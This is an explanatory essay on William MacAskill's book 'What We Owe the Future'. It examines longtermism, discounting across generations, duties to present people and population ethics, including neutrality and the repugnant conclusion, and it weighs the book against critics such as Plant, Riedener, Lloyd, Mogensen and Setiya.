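# William MacAskill's "What We Owe the Future" on impartiality across generations

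## The book's case that people in the distant future count

*What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a book of moral philosophy by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others. For some years he took this to mean helping the world's poorest people. In the book he argues for looking thousands and even millions of years ahead. He wrote it for general readers, so he relies mostly on history and short imagined cases.

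### Longtermism and strong longtermism

MacAskill defines longtermism as the claim that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Longtermism allows other priorities, such as relieving present poverty, to be equally important, but strong longtermism does not.

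When MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, he gave it the stronger meaning, a view about what matters most in our actions. In *'Longtermism'*, an online post about the definition, MacAskill (2019) instead used the word without a qualifier for the weaker view, partly because he expected most people to find that view attractive, while even supporters of the stronger one found it unintuitive. The post also defines strong longtermism more exactly. On this definition, in a wide range of decisions, the best option will be among the few with the best expected effects after some distant date, say 1,000 years from now, and nearer effects serve only to choose between those few.

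MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend strong longtermism in a separate paper, but in the book MacAskill argues only for the weaker view. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists both the paper and the book as canonical statements of longtermism. MacAskill gave two reasons for his choice in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that he co-founded. First, he guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding future generations and said he would be very happy if the share reached 1%, so it hardly matters yet whether the right figure is higher still. Second, he felt sure of the weak claim and was much less willing to defend the strong one in public. The weaker view persists in the publisher's description of the Oxford volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which uses the phrase "one of the key moral priorities".

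MacAskill's argument has three premises:

1. Future people count.
2. There could be a great many of them.
3. We can make their lives go better.

MacAskill thinks none of these claims is particularly controversial. He spends only a few pages arguing that future people count, and most of the book on the claim that people now can make future lives go better, which rests on history and on judgements about technology.

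### Whether the date of a harm matters

A hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and it shatters. If the hiker leaves the pieces there, a child will later cut herself badly on them. MacAskill argues that it makes no difference to the hiker's decision whether this happens in a week, a decade or a century: "Harm is harm, whenever it occurs." Michael Plant (2023) points out in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* that the case comes from Derek Parfit, who did much to start the modern debate about future generations. MacAskill's next case is a plague that will kill thousands of people in a town unless someone stops it. Here the person deciding did not cause the plague and can only help, but the date of the outbreak still seems irrelevant.

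Both cases change only the date of the harm. The child's injury is certain and equally bad whenever it happens. This fairly tests whether the date matters on its own, but in practice later harms are usually also less certain. A person may reasonably do less about a doubtful harm than about a certain one. The reason is the doubt, however, and equal doubt about a harm next week would justify doing equally little. The bottle case also doesn't establish how much anyone must give up for future people, because the hiker gives up only a minute or two.

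MacAskill argues that just as people matter even if they live thousands of miles away, they matter even if they live thousands of years away. Plant rejects the comparison because people in the far future may never exist, an objection that concerns population ethics more than distance in time. MacAskill adds that ordinary practice already reflects the idea. Nobody who disposes of radioactive waste is indifferent to poisoning people centuries from now, and Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper in the Iroquois Confederacy, describes a principle of weighing each decision by the welfare of the seventh generation to come. But seven generations is only about two centuries, and much everyday concern for posterity extends roughly that far. Extending it to a million years requires the further argument that if one century makes no difference to how much a person matters, it is hard to say which later century would.

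The principle behind this case is impartiality across generations, which means giving a person's interests the same weight whenever that person lives. MacAskill offered a test for it in a comment under his 2019 post. If everyone in a world is moved to different dates and each person's wellbeing stays the same, the new world is exactly as good as the old one. In the book he makes a weaker claim, that future people matter significantly, and he allows extra weight for family, friends, fellow citizens and people who have benefited us.

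### Pure time preference

The bottle and the plague are cases against pure time preference, which means counting a benefit or harm for less only because it comes later. Even a tiny yearly reduction has an enormous effect over long periods. Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, supposes that each year's goods count 99.99% as much as the previous year's. Our interests would then outweigh the equal interests of people living a million years from now by a factor of more than 10⁴³. A trillion people alive then would together count for far less than a billionth of one person today.

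That figure applies to the end of a million years, and the weight falls slowly until then. If population and wellbeing stay constant, an endless future at Riedener's rate counts for as much as 10,000 years of life at full weight, because 1 divided by 0.0001 is 10,000. A rate this low would mainly rule out arguments that depend on millions of years, and people in the coming millennia would still have a large claim on us.

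Economists tend to use higher rates, though not all of their discounting is pure time preference. If people in future are richer, an extra pound will do less for them, and that is a reason to discount money and not wellbeing. The standard formula adds the two parts together:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Only δ bears on whether a future person's wellbeing counts for less. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) surveyed philosophers who had published on discounting and compared their preferred values with those from an earlier survey of economists. The median pure time preference was 0.075% a year among philosophers and 0.5% among economists. The philosophers' median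 η was 1.25, so with growth of 1.5% a year their medians give a discount rate of 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.5, or about 1.95%, nearly all of it from growth.

The table sets out what different values of δ imply. The highest, 1.5%, is the one that MacAskill regards as typical of economists.

| Pure time preference per year | Weight of a person 1,000 years ahead | An endless future adds up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Riedener's example) | nine tenths | 10,000 years |
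| 0.075% (median philosopher) | about a half | about 1,300 years |
| 0.5% (median economist) | 1 in 150 | 200 years |
| 1.5% | 1 in 3.7 million | about 67 years |

Most philosophers think δ should be zero. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, report that most deny that wellbeing should lose weight with time. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, disagrees with the majority but concedes that it includes almost everyone who has written on the subject. Zero was also the most common answer that Nesje and colleagues received, though only 14 philosophers gave them a figure for pure time preference, which is few to base a median on. However, the experts who wanted a positive figure most often cited the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity. This reason concerns whether future people will exist, so the median probably overstates how many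 philosophers favour pure time preference as such.

Their main reason is that a date seems morally irrelevant. The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Lloyd quotes, argues that it may be right to favour people who are needier or more deserving, but that being born later is no more relevant than race or gender. Riedener imagines that at midnight tonight, without anyone noticing, the universe freezes for a thousand years and then carries on. Nobody would have less reason today to buy a present for a partner's birthday later in the week, although the birthday would be a thousand years further away. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the freeze would make the present worth 3.7 million times less. A defender of time preference could answer that only time in which something happens should count, but then the events matter rather than the time itself, and the defender has to say which events make later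 people count for less.

Lloyd describes a case that supports giving more weight to people nearer in time. A person shut in a military bunker for life can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, the other the 6,000 inhabitants of a different town in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with would save the 5,000. A 2003 survey by Shane Frederick gives some support to each side. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years is as bad as one next year, yet the median respondent wanted 324 lives saved a century from now to match 100 saved this year. Lloyd suggests that people may think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. But respondents may also doubt that a promise to save lives in a century will come true, as Frederick suspected. On the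 version of time preference that Lloyd finds plausible, a person's weight falls with distance in time and then levels off above zero, so very large numbers of distant people could still matter a great deal.

Arif Ahmed (2022), a Cambridge philosopher who once taught MacAskill, doubts that arguments of this kind can settle anything. Following David Hume, he traces moral judgement to sympathy, which is strongest for the people we see most often, and holds that nobody can prove it wrong to care about one thing more than another. If so, MacAskill cannot prove that anybody must care about people in the year 25,000. But nobody can prove that a rich person must care about a famine on another continent either, and most people who accept Hume's account still think we should. Ahmed's point limits moral argument in general, so it gives no special reason to disregard future people.

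### How many people there could be

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. MacAskill calculates that if humanity survives for a million years with its population at today's level, 80 trillion people are still to come, or 10,000 for each person now alive. This assumes lifetimes of about a century, so roughly eight billion new people live in each of 10,000 centuries. (In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the ratio at 1,000 to one, without showing the calculation.) The earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and if humanity lasts that long, the ratio passes a million to one.

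Nobody knows how long humanity will last, so MacAskill uses expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A 10% chance of surviving for 500 million years contributes 50 million years to humanity's life expectancy. He says the total would be over 50 million years because the other 90% of cases also add some time. A 1% chance of surviving until ordinary star formation ends, more than a trillion years from now, gives a life expectancy of over ten billion years.

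The probabilities here are illustrations, not forecasts, and the averages can mislead. If humanity has a 10% chance of lasting 500 million years and a 90% chance of dying out within a few centuries, its life expectancy is still about 50 million years, but almost all of that comes from the less likely outcome. People who distrust decisions that depend on unlikely outcomes will find this less impressive than MacAskill does, especially as the probabilities shrink. The figure of 80 trillion doesn't require this kind of averaging, because it assumes only that humanity survives as long as a typical mammal species.

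Population size could change as well. MacAskill notes that a smaller future population can fall short of today's by at most eight billion, while a larger one could exceed it by much more. At the population density of the Netherlands, the world would hold 70 billion people at a time. He thinks the total number of future people can't be estimated precisely and doesn't need to be, since it is immense on any reasonable assumptions.

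### Whether the conclusion follows

Someone could accept all of this and still reject longtermism. Plant shows this with a parody whose premises are that philosophers matter, that there could be many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Nobody would conclude that improving philosophers' lives is a key moral priority, a view Plant calls "philosopherism". MacAskill's argument has the same form, which is invalid because the premises can be true and the conclusion false. Almost any other group could replace philosophers in the parody, and if every group is a key priority, the phrase means nothing. Plant adds that MacAskill never defines "key moral priority" or compares longtermism with rival priorities such as global poverty.

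The objection succeeds against the three premises as stated. A longtermist can treat it as a fault in the book's presentation and still accept longtermism. This reply leaves open how much society should spend on the long term, and MacAskill needs to establish only that it should spend a lot more than it does now. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on something the three premises leave out.

Scale alone does not get rid of the parody, even though there are few philosophers now and there may be trillions of future people. If one person in 10,000 becomes a philosopher, the 80 trillion people of the next million years will include eight billion philosophers, as many as there are people alive today. But philosophers are not especially neglected. They can vote and publish, and they benefit from whatever helps people in general. Future people, as MacAskill stresses, cannot vote, bargain or trade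 with us, so they have no way to press their interests on anyone now.

So the argument needs a further premise, roughly that if we can do a very large amount of good for a group at a reasonable cost, and society now does far too little for that group, then doing more for it is a key priority. In 2019, MacAskill proposed a minimal definition of longtermism that included part of this premise, the claim that society currently privileges people alive today over people who will live later. He accepted that, on this definition, longtermism would stop being true if society ever came to care enough about the future.

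Riedener identifies a much stronger premise that would also complete the argument, namely that when we can expect to affect billions or quadrillions of people, we ought to do so, almost whatever else is at stake. On this premise, a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10²⁴ people counts as affecting 10¹⁵, and outweighs promises, loyalty to friends and even the duty not to harm. This leads to strong longtermism, but Riedener notes that MacAskill leaves the premise out of the book and draws a weaker conclusion. The premise about neglect is easier to accept, but it depends on facts about what society already does, and MacAskill has offered little on these beyond his guess of 0.1%. The true share is hard to estimate, partly because spending on clean energy or pandemic defence protects both present and future people.

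## Whether duties to people alive today come first

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and many would add that they owe more to strangers alive today than to strangers in the year 10,000. MacAskill accepts a good deal of this, and in chapter 1 he grants two reasons for caring more about people alive now. The first is partiality, giving extra weight to people with whom one has a special relationship. The second is reciprocity, the reason to benefit people because they have benefited you. It applies to the teachers, shopkeepers, engineers and taxpayers who have done something for us, but not to people born a thousand years from now.

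For these two reasons, the book claims only that future people "matter significantly" and doesn't insist on equal weight. MacAskill argues that we can care more about our own children without ignoring the interests of strangers, and that we can likewise care more about our contemporaries without ignoring the interests of our descendants.

### What the book concedes

To show what we owe people when neither reason applies, MacAskill imagines that we discover Atlantis, a vast civilisation at the bottom of the sea. Our waste poisons its citizens, and they recycle the metal from our sunken ships. We have no ties to the Atlanteans and owe them no repayment, yet we should still take seriously how our actions affect them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all duties come from relationships. It is less helpful on priorities, because a country could give Atlantis serious consideration and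 still spend nearly all its money at home. The example also relies on poisoning, and most people think the duty not to poison strangers is stricter than the duty to help them.

In a note, MacAskill suggests that reciprocity may also count in favour of future people. Past generations bred the plants we eat, built up medical knowledge and fought for legal reforms. We can't repay them, so perhaps we should "pay it forward" to those who come next. He is right to be tentative, because a debt to the farmers of 3000 BC does not obviously pass to the people of AD 5000. Even if it does, its size depends on how much we received, so it doesn't grow with the number of people still to come.

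MacAskill's introduction sounds stronger than chapter 1 because he writes there that, impartially considered, future people count for no less than the present generation. "Impartially" limits this claim to how much people matter from no particular person's point of view, so it is consistent with chapter 1, where he allows that someone with a family and a country may have further reasons of their own. As Mogensen points out in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, a 2019 working paper, he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status.

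In the closing chapter, MacAskill writes that people who want to improve the long-term future should still respect others' rights. He says that calculations that seem to justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice. He adds that harming people is plausibly wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. This second point applies even in the rare case where such a calculation is correct.

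### Three arguments for favouring present people

In *Save the Children's Children*, a review of the book, the philosopher Julian Baggini says these concessions are too small. He thinks it monstrous for parents to deny that other people's children deserve affection just as much as theirs do, but equally monstrous for them to feel no more love for their own child than for anyone else's. Special responsibility for some people is part of being human, he argues, and equal concern for everyone who will ever live would make us "more like gods than human beings". He thinks MacAskill dismisses this objection in a single page.

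This goes too far as an account of the book, since chapter 1 rejects equal weighting outright. But Baggini has a point about the single page. MacAskill says that special relationships do not change the upshot of his argument, but he doesn't say how much extra weight they justify, and a conclusion about priorities depends on that. Baggini doesn't say either. He treats future people like people on the other side of the planet, to whom he thinks we owe something, but less than to those we share our lives with. That is a reason to put people close to us before everyone else, but not to put living strangers before future ones.

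Lloyd does rank them, holding that nearness in time itself strengthens the duty to save people, so that we are sometimes required, not just allowed, to save a smaller group sooner. His argument starts from what he calls a region of moral concern, which contains every event that the laws of nature allow a person to influence from a given moment on. Nobody today can have a duty to prevent the Second World War, because it lies outside everyone's region. In his bunker case, the person with the missiles shares nearly all of this region with the people who will die in five days. She shares less of it with those who will die in seventy years, because by then seventy years of events will be beyond anyone's reach. Lloyd argues that sharing a moral burden in this way is a relationship, rather like friendship or common nationality, that can strengthen duties.

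He admits that he can't yet define the degree of overlap in general, and this is a serious gap. If the future lasts a million years, seventy years is less than 0.01 per cent of it. So on a simple measure, both towns share almost the whole region with the person in the bunker, and the argument gives hardly any reason to favour the first town.

Mogensen proposes that kinship may justify favouring nearer generations. The next generation consists of our children, the one after that of our grandchildren, and the ties weaken with each step. But most future people will not be descendants of any given person, so to that person they are all equally strangers. Mogensen answers by treating humanity as a group. Suppose three people are drowning, a stranger and one child of each of two mothers. The mothers can save two of the three, but only by acting together. Neither mother individually has a reason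 to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones. Mogensen leaves open whether "the world community now" is the kind of thing that can have reasons, and he thinks morality requires much less partiality of this sort than it permits.

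### Whether numbers outweigh special ties

Riedener gives the main reply, although he criticizes strong longtermism. He argues that kinship, gratitude and friendship justify caring more about some people than about strangers, but that strangers still count for a lot. Ukrainians, for example, matter greatly to people with no connection to Ukraine. If we could affect a quadrillion unrelated people living today, that would seem more pressing than almost anything else, and special ties give us no reason to care less about people in the far future than about these strangers.

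Mogensen accepts the same limit. He considers reducing the weight we give future people by 1.5% a year, so that one of us would count for more than 1,700 of our descendants 500 years from now. We would then also have to value one of us above 1,700 living strangers, which he calls an excessive degree of clan loyalty. The problem remains even if no one is a stranger to humanity as a whole, because we could ask the same question about human beings discovered on another planet. He thinks it plausible that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500 of a present person's, and concludes that large enough future populations could still dominate our decisions.

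Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people now or reduce the risk of human extinction by one in a million, and that 80 trillion future lives depend on humanity's survival. The second option would save an expected 80 trillion ÷ 1 million, or 80 million, lives. To favor the first option, the government would have to count each present person more than 80 million ÷ 1,000, or 80,000, times as much as each future person. This calculation treats lives that are never lived as losses, but many philosophers deny that they are.

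| Cut in extinction risk | Expected future lives | Weight of a present person at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 80 million | 80,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 800,000 | 800 |
| 1 in a billion | 80,000 | 80 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 800 | 0.8 |

Mogensen says that common-sense morality lets parents weight their own child's welfare at hundreds or thousands of times that of unrelated people in poor countries, as they do when they buy luxuries instead of giving the money away. Even those weights are well short of 80,000, and the 1,000 people in the example are mostly strangers to whoever is deciding. With a weight of 500, future people take priority in the first two rows and present people in the third. In the last row, present people take priority even without partiality. Within this range, the answer depends at least as much on how far anyone can reduce the risk as on how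 much we may favour people alive today.

Lloyd's view is harder to answer in this way. He thinks we have a special tie to everyone alive today, even strangers, so he can count future people for less than living strangers. He also thinks a distant person's weight levels off above zero, but that doesn't rule out a ratio of 80,000 to 1, since the ratio he calls extremely implausible is a billion to one.

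Lloyd tests his view on a donor with $3,500, using estimates published between 2017 and 2019. The money would save about one life if given to the Against Malaria Foundation. The most favourable estimate for preventing extinction from biotechnology was $0.10 per year of life, or $7 for a life of 70 years, so the same sum would add 500 future lives in expectation. Preventing malaria therefore comes first if a distant life counts for less than about 1/500 of a present one, which Lloyd finds reasonably plausible. But $0.10 is the bottom of a very wide range. At the top, $100 per year of life, a future life costs $7,000, and preventing malaria comes first even if present and future lives count equally.

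In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek defend having less concern for people further in the future, partly because of special duties and overlapping moral concern. They think the case for reducing existential risk probably still holds.

### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about living strangers. He assumes that a life goes well partly because it contains certain goods, such as friendship, achievement and virtue, and not only because it is pleasant or satisfies desires. He also assumes that life in the far future will be radically different from ours. People a million years from now might, for instance, sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets of different sizes move around them.

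Riedener's first reason is authenticity. He gives the example of Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. He argues that something is wrong with her life because she builds it around a value she doesn't appreciate. In his view, people who act for the far future are in a worse position, since they don't even know which goods they are promoting. They can aim only at welfare in general, whatever it turns out to consist of, whereas a donor to Oxfam knows roughly what makes a present life better.

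The other reason is meaning. A sperm donor, Egan, fathers a child, Imani, whom her mother Djamila raises with great care. Imani's good life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because it expresses Djamila's values and efforts. According to Riedener, this would still be true if Egan had affected Imani's life as deeply as Djamila did, but through a string of accidents. Our effects on people a million years from now would be like Egan's, because countless events that we cannot foresee or control will come in between.

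One worry is that it is self-indulgent to give weight to the meaning of one's own life. Riedener replies with the example of Kaya, a politician who improves schools in Eritrea although she could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating money to improve Chinese factory farms. Kaya may choose the schools because she cares about Eritreans and education, without thinking about the meaning of her own life.

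It is less clear how much these reasons weigh against very large numbers. Riedener recognizes that if present people counted for some fixed multiple of what future people do, a large enough future population would always outweigh them. He suggests instead that at some point, in some contexts, present people take priority however many future people are at stake. He doesn't say where that point is, and he accepts that a person could do quite a lot for the far future without leading an inauthentic life. He is therefore arguing against strong longtermism, and he says his arguments are compatible with the book's weaker view, depending on what a "key priority" is.

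Both reasons are open to challenge. Riedener credits the philosopher Jacob Barrett with the objection that few projects seem more meaningful than safeguarding humanity's future. Riedener answers that the flourishing of our species may be a goal we can appreciate, but that its importance would then no longer depend on the number of future people, so it would not outweigh everything else. Another response is to divide the work, so that individuals live by values they understand while governments and foundations look after the long term. This seems right, though limited. Riedener's leading example is a choice by the United States between aid to Ukraine and research on AI safety, and it is hard to see how a worry about inauthentic lives could apply to a government. Authenticity is also a weaker objection to preventing suffering than to promoting unknown goods. We know what pain is like, and if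 people in a million years can feel it, we can care about sparing them.

### Weaker rights for people who do not yet exist

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of rights, which concerns what we owe to particular people regardless of how things turn out. Suppose we know that climate change will do great damage in two thousand years, and we spend the money that could limit it on trivial benefits for ourselves. Floris thinks we already wrong the people of that time, even if a later generation solves the problem and nobody suffers. He explains how we can wrong people who don't exist by arguing that "expected persons", those sufficiently likely to exist, have rights against us now.

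Floris argues that future people have weaker rights than people alive today. On this view, if one thing is valuable only for the sake of another, the second is more valuable. For example, the opportunity to educate a deprived community matters only because educating it matters. Likewise, being an expected person matters only because being a person does, so people who already exist have a higher status. Future people have a lower status only until they exist, when they become our full equals.

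In Floris's view, a weaker right can still take priority if its holder has more at stake, so protecting future people from severe climate damage comes before trivial benefits to us. When the interests are equally weighty, present people come first, as in a choice between preventing the same climate damage and feeding people who have long gone without basic nutrition. He concludes that his view rules out strong longtermism but allows the book's claim that the long term is a key moral priority.

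This argument has two difficulties. A child who cuts herself on broken glass in a century will be a full person when it happens, and that injury is what we are trying to prevent, so it isn't obvious why her lower status today should make preventing it less urgent. Floris also compares rights of equal weight without saying what happens when there are far more people on one side. If the claims of many expected persons add up, enough of them could outweigh the claims of a few present people, and strong longtermism might survive. To rule this out, he needs a further premise that limits how far claims can add up.

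### When the stakes are very high

Greaves and MacAskill try to show that strong longtermism doesn't depend on consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. Their paper on strong longtermism argues roughly as follows:

1. When the stakes are very high, we ought to choose one of the options with nearly the best outcome, as long as this breaks no serious moral constraint and asks for only a modest personal sacrifice.
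2. In the most important decisions people face today, the stakes are very high and both conditions hold.
3. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option with nearly the best outcome, and such options are the ones that do most for the far future.

The first step has a good deal of support in ordinary morality. Almost everyone thinks we should break a lunch appointment to save a life, and that the case for helping gets stronger as the number of lives rises. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, also rely on a fairly modest moral claim, that all the consequences of our actions matter. Someone can accept this and still believe in rights and special duties. Riedener himself thinks that directly saving quadrillions of our contemporaries, if we could, would outweigh almost any competing concern. He objects only that the demand is much weaker when the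 people are so distant and different from us.

Some non-consequentialists object more generally to measuring the stakes by adding up the claims of an enormous number of people. They instead compare what each person stands to gain. In the example above, each of the 1,000 people would be certain to gain their life, while each possible future person would gain a one-in-a-million chance of life. When claims are compared one at a time, those of the present people are far stronger, however many future people there are.

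But this way of counting gives implausible results even among people alive today. Imagine that a billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, and we can either remove that risk or save one other person who will otherwise certainly die. If we save the one, we should expect about 1,000 of the others to die. Comparing claims one at a time favours saving the one, which very few people would accept as public health policy. The objection to Greaves and MacAskill therefore needs a rule that lets small risks add up in this case but not across future generations.

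The two conditions in the first step also limit the conclusion, so it neither requires parents to neglect their children nor permits harming people for the sake of the future. It applies most clearly to money and working time that people already intend to use for helping strangers, because neither partiality nor the duty not to harm conflicts with it there. It is harder to accept when applied more widely. We set aside many ordinary concerns in an emergency partly because emergencies end, but the far future will be about as large next year as it is now and will have about as strong a claim on us.

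## Whether it is good for more happy people to exist

Weighing 80 trillion future lives against 1,000 present ones makes sense only if it is a loss when people never come to exist. Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. With eight billion people alive, the war that kills everybody causes 80 million more deaths. But if the 1% who survive the smaller war would rebuild, and humanity would then last as long as a typical mammal species, extinction also prevents about 80 trillion lives, a million times as many. Mogensen accordingly holds in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on how good the future would be.

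Many people don't regard those missing lives as a loss. They hold the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson gave the view its slogan in 1973: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. MacAskill accepts that on this view extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive and end art and science. But making the future good while it lasts would matter much more than making it long. Neutrality therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction but leaves the case for trajectory changes mostly intact.

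### How easily identities change

In Chapter 8, which deals with these questions, MacAskill points out that small changes in timing affect who is born. If a couple conceives a month later, a different egg meets a different sperm and a different child is born. Even a short delay usually changes the sperm. A driver who holds up traffic for a few minutes shifts the schedules of many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. The delay usually changes which child they have, and those children go on to change other people's schedules. Within a few generations, almost any large decision leads to an entirely different set of people being born.

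This leads to the non-identity problem. Suppose a government burns cheap coal instead of building clean power, and people two hundred years later live in a hotter, poorer world. Their lives are still worth living, and if the government had chosen clean power, different people would have existed instead. So burning coal made none of them worse off, yet it still seems the worse choice.

Plant thinks this undermines the book's third premise, that we can make future people's lives go better. If a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela, it isn't better for Angela. Plant holds that existing is never better for a person than not existing, so the policy isn't better for Bob either. The natural reply is to reword the premise to say that we can ensure that whoever lives in the future has a better life, which can make the world better without being better for any particular person. Most people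 who object to the coal already think something like this. It doesn't commit them to wanting more people, since they can prefer the happier of two equally large populations and still be neutral about size.

### The arguments against neutrality

MacAskill starts from the claim that it is clearly bad to create a child whose whole life will be agony. He thinks any argument for this claim also shows that it is good to create a child who will flourish. He also imagines happy children he knows growing up to lead rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that the world is a little better because they exist.

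Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, disputes both points. Vinding argues that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, while nobody is deprived of pleasure if nobody exists. Someone can therefore consistently oppose creating misery without favouring the creation of happiness. Children who already exist also have hopes that an early death would frustrate, so the example may show only that it is good for their lives to continue. Vinding also questions MacAskill's use of a survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in which respondents were as positive about adding a happy person as they were negative about adding an unhappy one. In the same study, people on average wanted at least three happy people for each unhappy one before they judged a population better than none. In a small pilot that asked about creating a new world, the median answer was 100 to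 one. These results are stronger evidence against weighing happiness and suffering equally than for neutrality, since people who were neutral about happy lives wouldn't accept any ratio.

MacAskill's most rigorous argument compares three options. A couple can have no child. They can conceive now and have a child with frequent migraines, whose wellbeing over a lifetime will be 60. Or they can wait and have a different child, free of migraines, whose wellbeing will be 80. If neutrality means that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then:

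1. Having the child at 60 is exactly as good as having no child.
2. Having the child at 80 is exactly as good as having no child.
3. So having the child at 60 is exactly as good as having the child at 80.

Nearly everyone thinks it better to wait, so neutrality in this form is false.

Defenders can drop the claim that having a child is exactly as good as staying childless. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of the book, Setiya (2022) says the two are "on a par", just as being a philosopher may be on a par with being a poet. Neither career is better, but they aren't equal either, because a small pay rise for philosophers would improve that career without making it better than poetry. Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, considers MacAskill's argument characteristically bad and replies that people needn't have a child, but if they do, they should have the one whose life will go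 better.

Both replies block the three-step argument, but being on a par has an odd consequence, which the philosopher John Broome identified. Take three outcomes:

1. Maria exists alone, with wellbeing 6.
2. Maria has 6 and a new person has 1.
3. Maria and the new person have 4 each.

Outcome 2 is no worse than outcome 1, since it only adds a life worth living. Outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, because the same two people share a larger total more equally. So outcome 3 can't be worse than outcome 1. But outcome 3 differs from outcome 1 only in that Maria has a third less wellbeing and a new person exists. If adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse, it shouldn't offset the harm to Maria, yet here it does. A defender of neutrality can reject one of the comparisons, but each is hard to give up.

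### Whether people who never exist are a loss

At a more basic level, Plant doubts that we can harm hypothetical people any more than we can harm James Bond. Nearly all far-future people are hypothetical, because whether they exist depends on our choices. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, so we can benefit or harm them. He therefore rejects the book's analogy between distance in time and distance in space, but grants that someone who definitely will exist should count just like a person alive today.

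Plant is right that the premise "future people count" hides this distinction, and that the book's opening cases don't test it. The child who steps on the hiker's glass will be born whether or not the hiker cleans it up. But a child whose whole life would be agony is also hypothetical, and her suffering is a decisive reason not to create her, so being hypothetical can't by itself stop a person from counting. Plant also needs Vinding's claim that possible misery counts but possible happiness doesn't.

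Setiya rejects the idea of a loss more directly. According to a survey of the book's reviews in City Journal, he finds it natural to think that a catastrophe killing 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as extinction. He argues that we should welcome a person's existence once they are born, but it doesn't follow that we should have seen their birth beforehand as an improvement. City Journal asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement. That question mostly restates the disagreement, since Setiya thinks a person's existence gives us a reason to be glad of it only once they exist.

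The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to this position in *Puzzles for Everyone* (2022). If happy lives add nothing, he argues, then utopia is no better in prospect than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people alive now could make up for the end of all future life. He asks anyone tempted by the party to imagine Cleopatra making that choice two thousand years ago. He adds that nobody is neutral in this way about their own future, because we would all rather have more years of bliss than die at once. The comparison with the rock is a stronger objection than the Cleopatra example, which is less decisive than it looks. We imagine her choice as people who already exist and would hate to lose our lives, but if she had held the party, nobody would have been around to regret it.

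Setiya holds a person-affecting view, on which a person's wellbeing counts differently depending on whether they exist now or will exist whatever we do. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, tests such views on imaginary cases in which one person divides into several, each with the original's memories and character. Suppose somebody could either live one superb life or divide into a vast number of people with lives barely worth living. If all those successors count as the original person's own future, enough of them seem to outweigh the superb life, which is the kind of result person-affecting views were meant to avoid. Thornley argues that these views either lead to such results or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Few people have firm intuitions about dividing, so this is weaker evidence than a case about ordinary children. But it suggests that some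 problems that seem to arise from creating new people actually arise from trading quality against quantity.

### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

MacAskill leans towards the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. This view easily explains why the couple should wait and why extinction is so bad. Its best-known difficulty is that it implies that for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

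| World | Who lives there | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion |
| A+ | 1 billion people at 101 and 999 billion at 0.5 | 600.5 billion |
| Z | 1,000 billion people at 1 | 1,000 billion |

This conclusion is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend only on adding up totals. A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since the same people have more wellbeing on average and share it equally. So Z is better than A, unless one of these steps is wrong or "better than" doesn't carry over from one step to the next.

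Views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have problems of their own. If we judge worlds by average wellbeing, adding people at −90 improves a hell in which everyone is at −100. A critical-level view counts a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds a set level above zero. With the level at 10, a person at 1 counts as −9, so Z is terrible. But ten such people count as −90 and one person in torment at −50 counts as −60, so adding the tormented person would be better than adding ten people whose lives are worth living.

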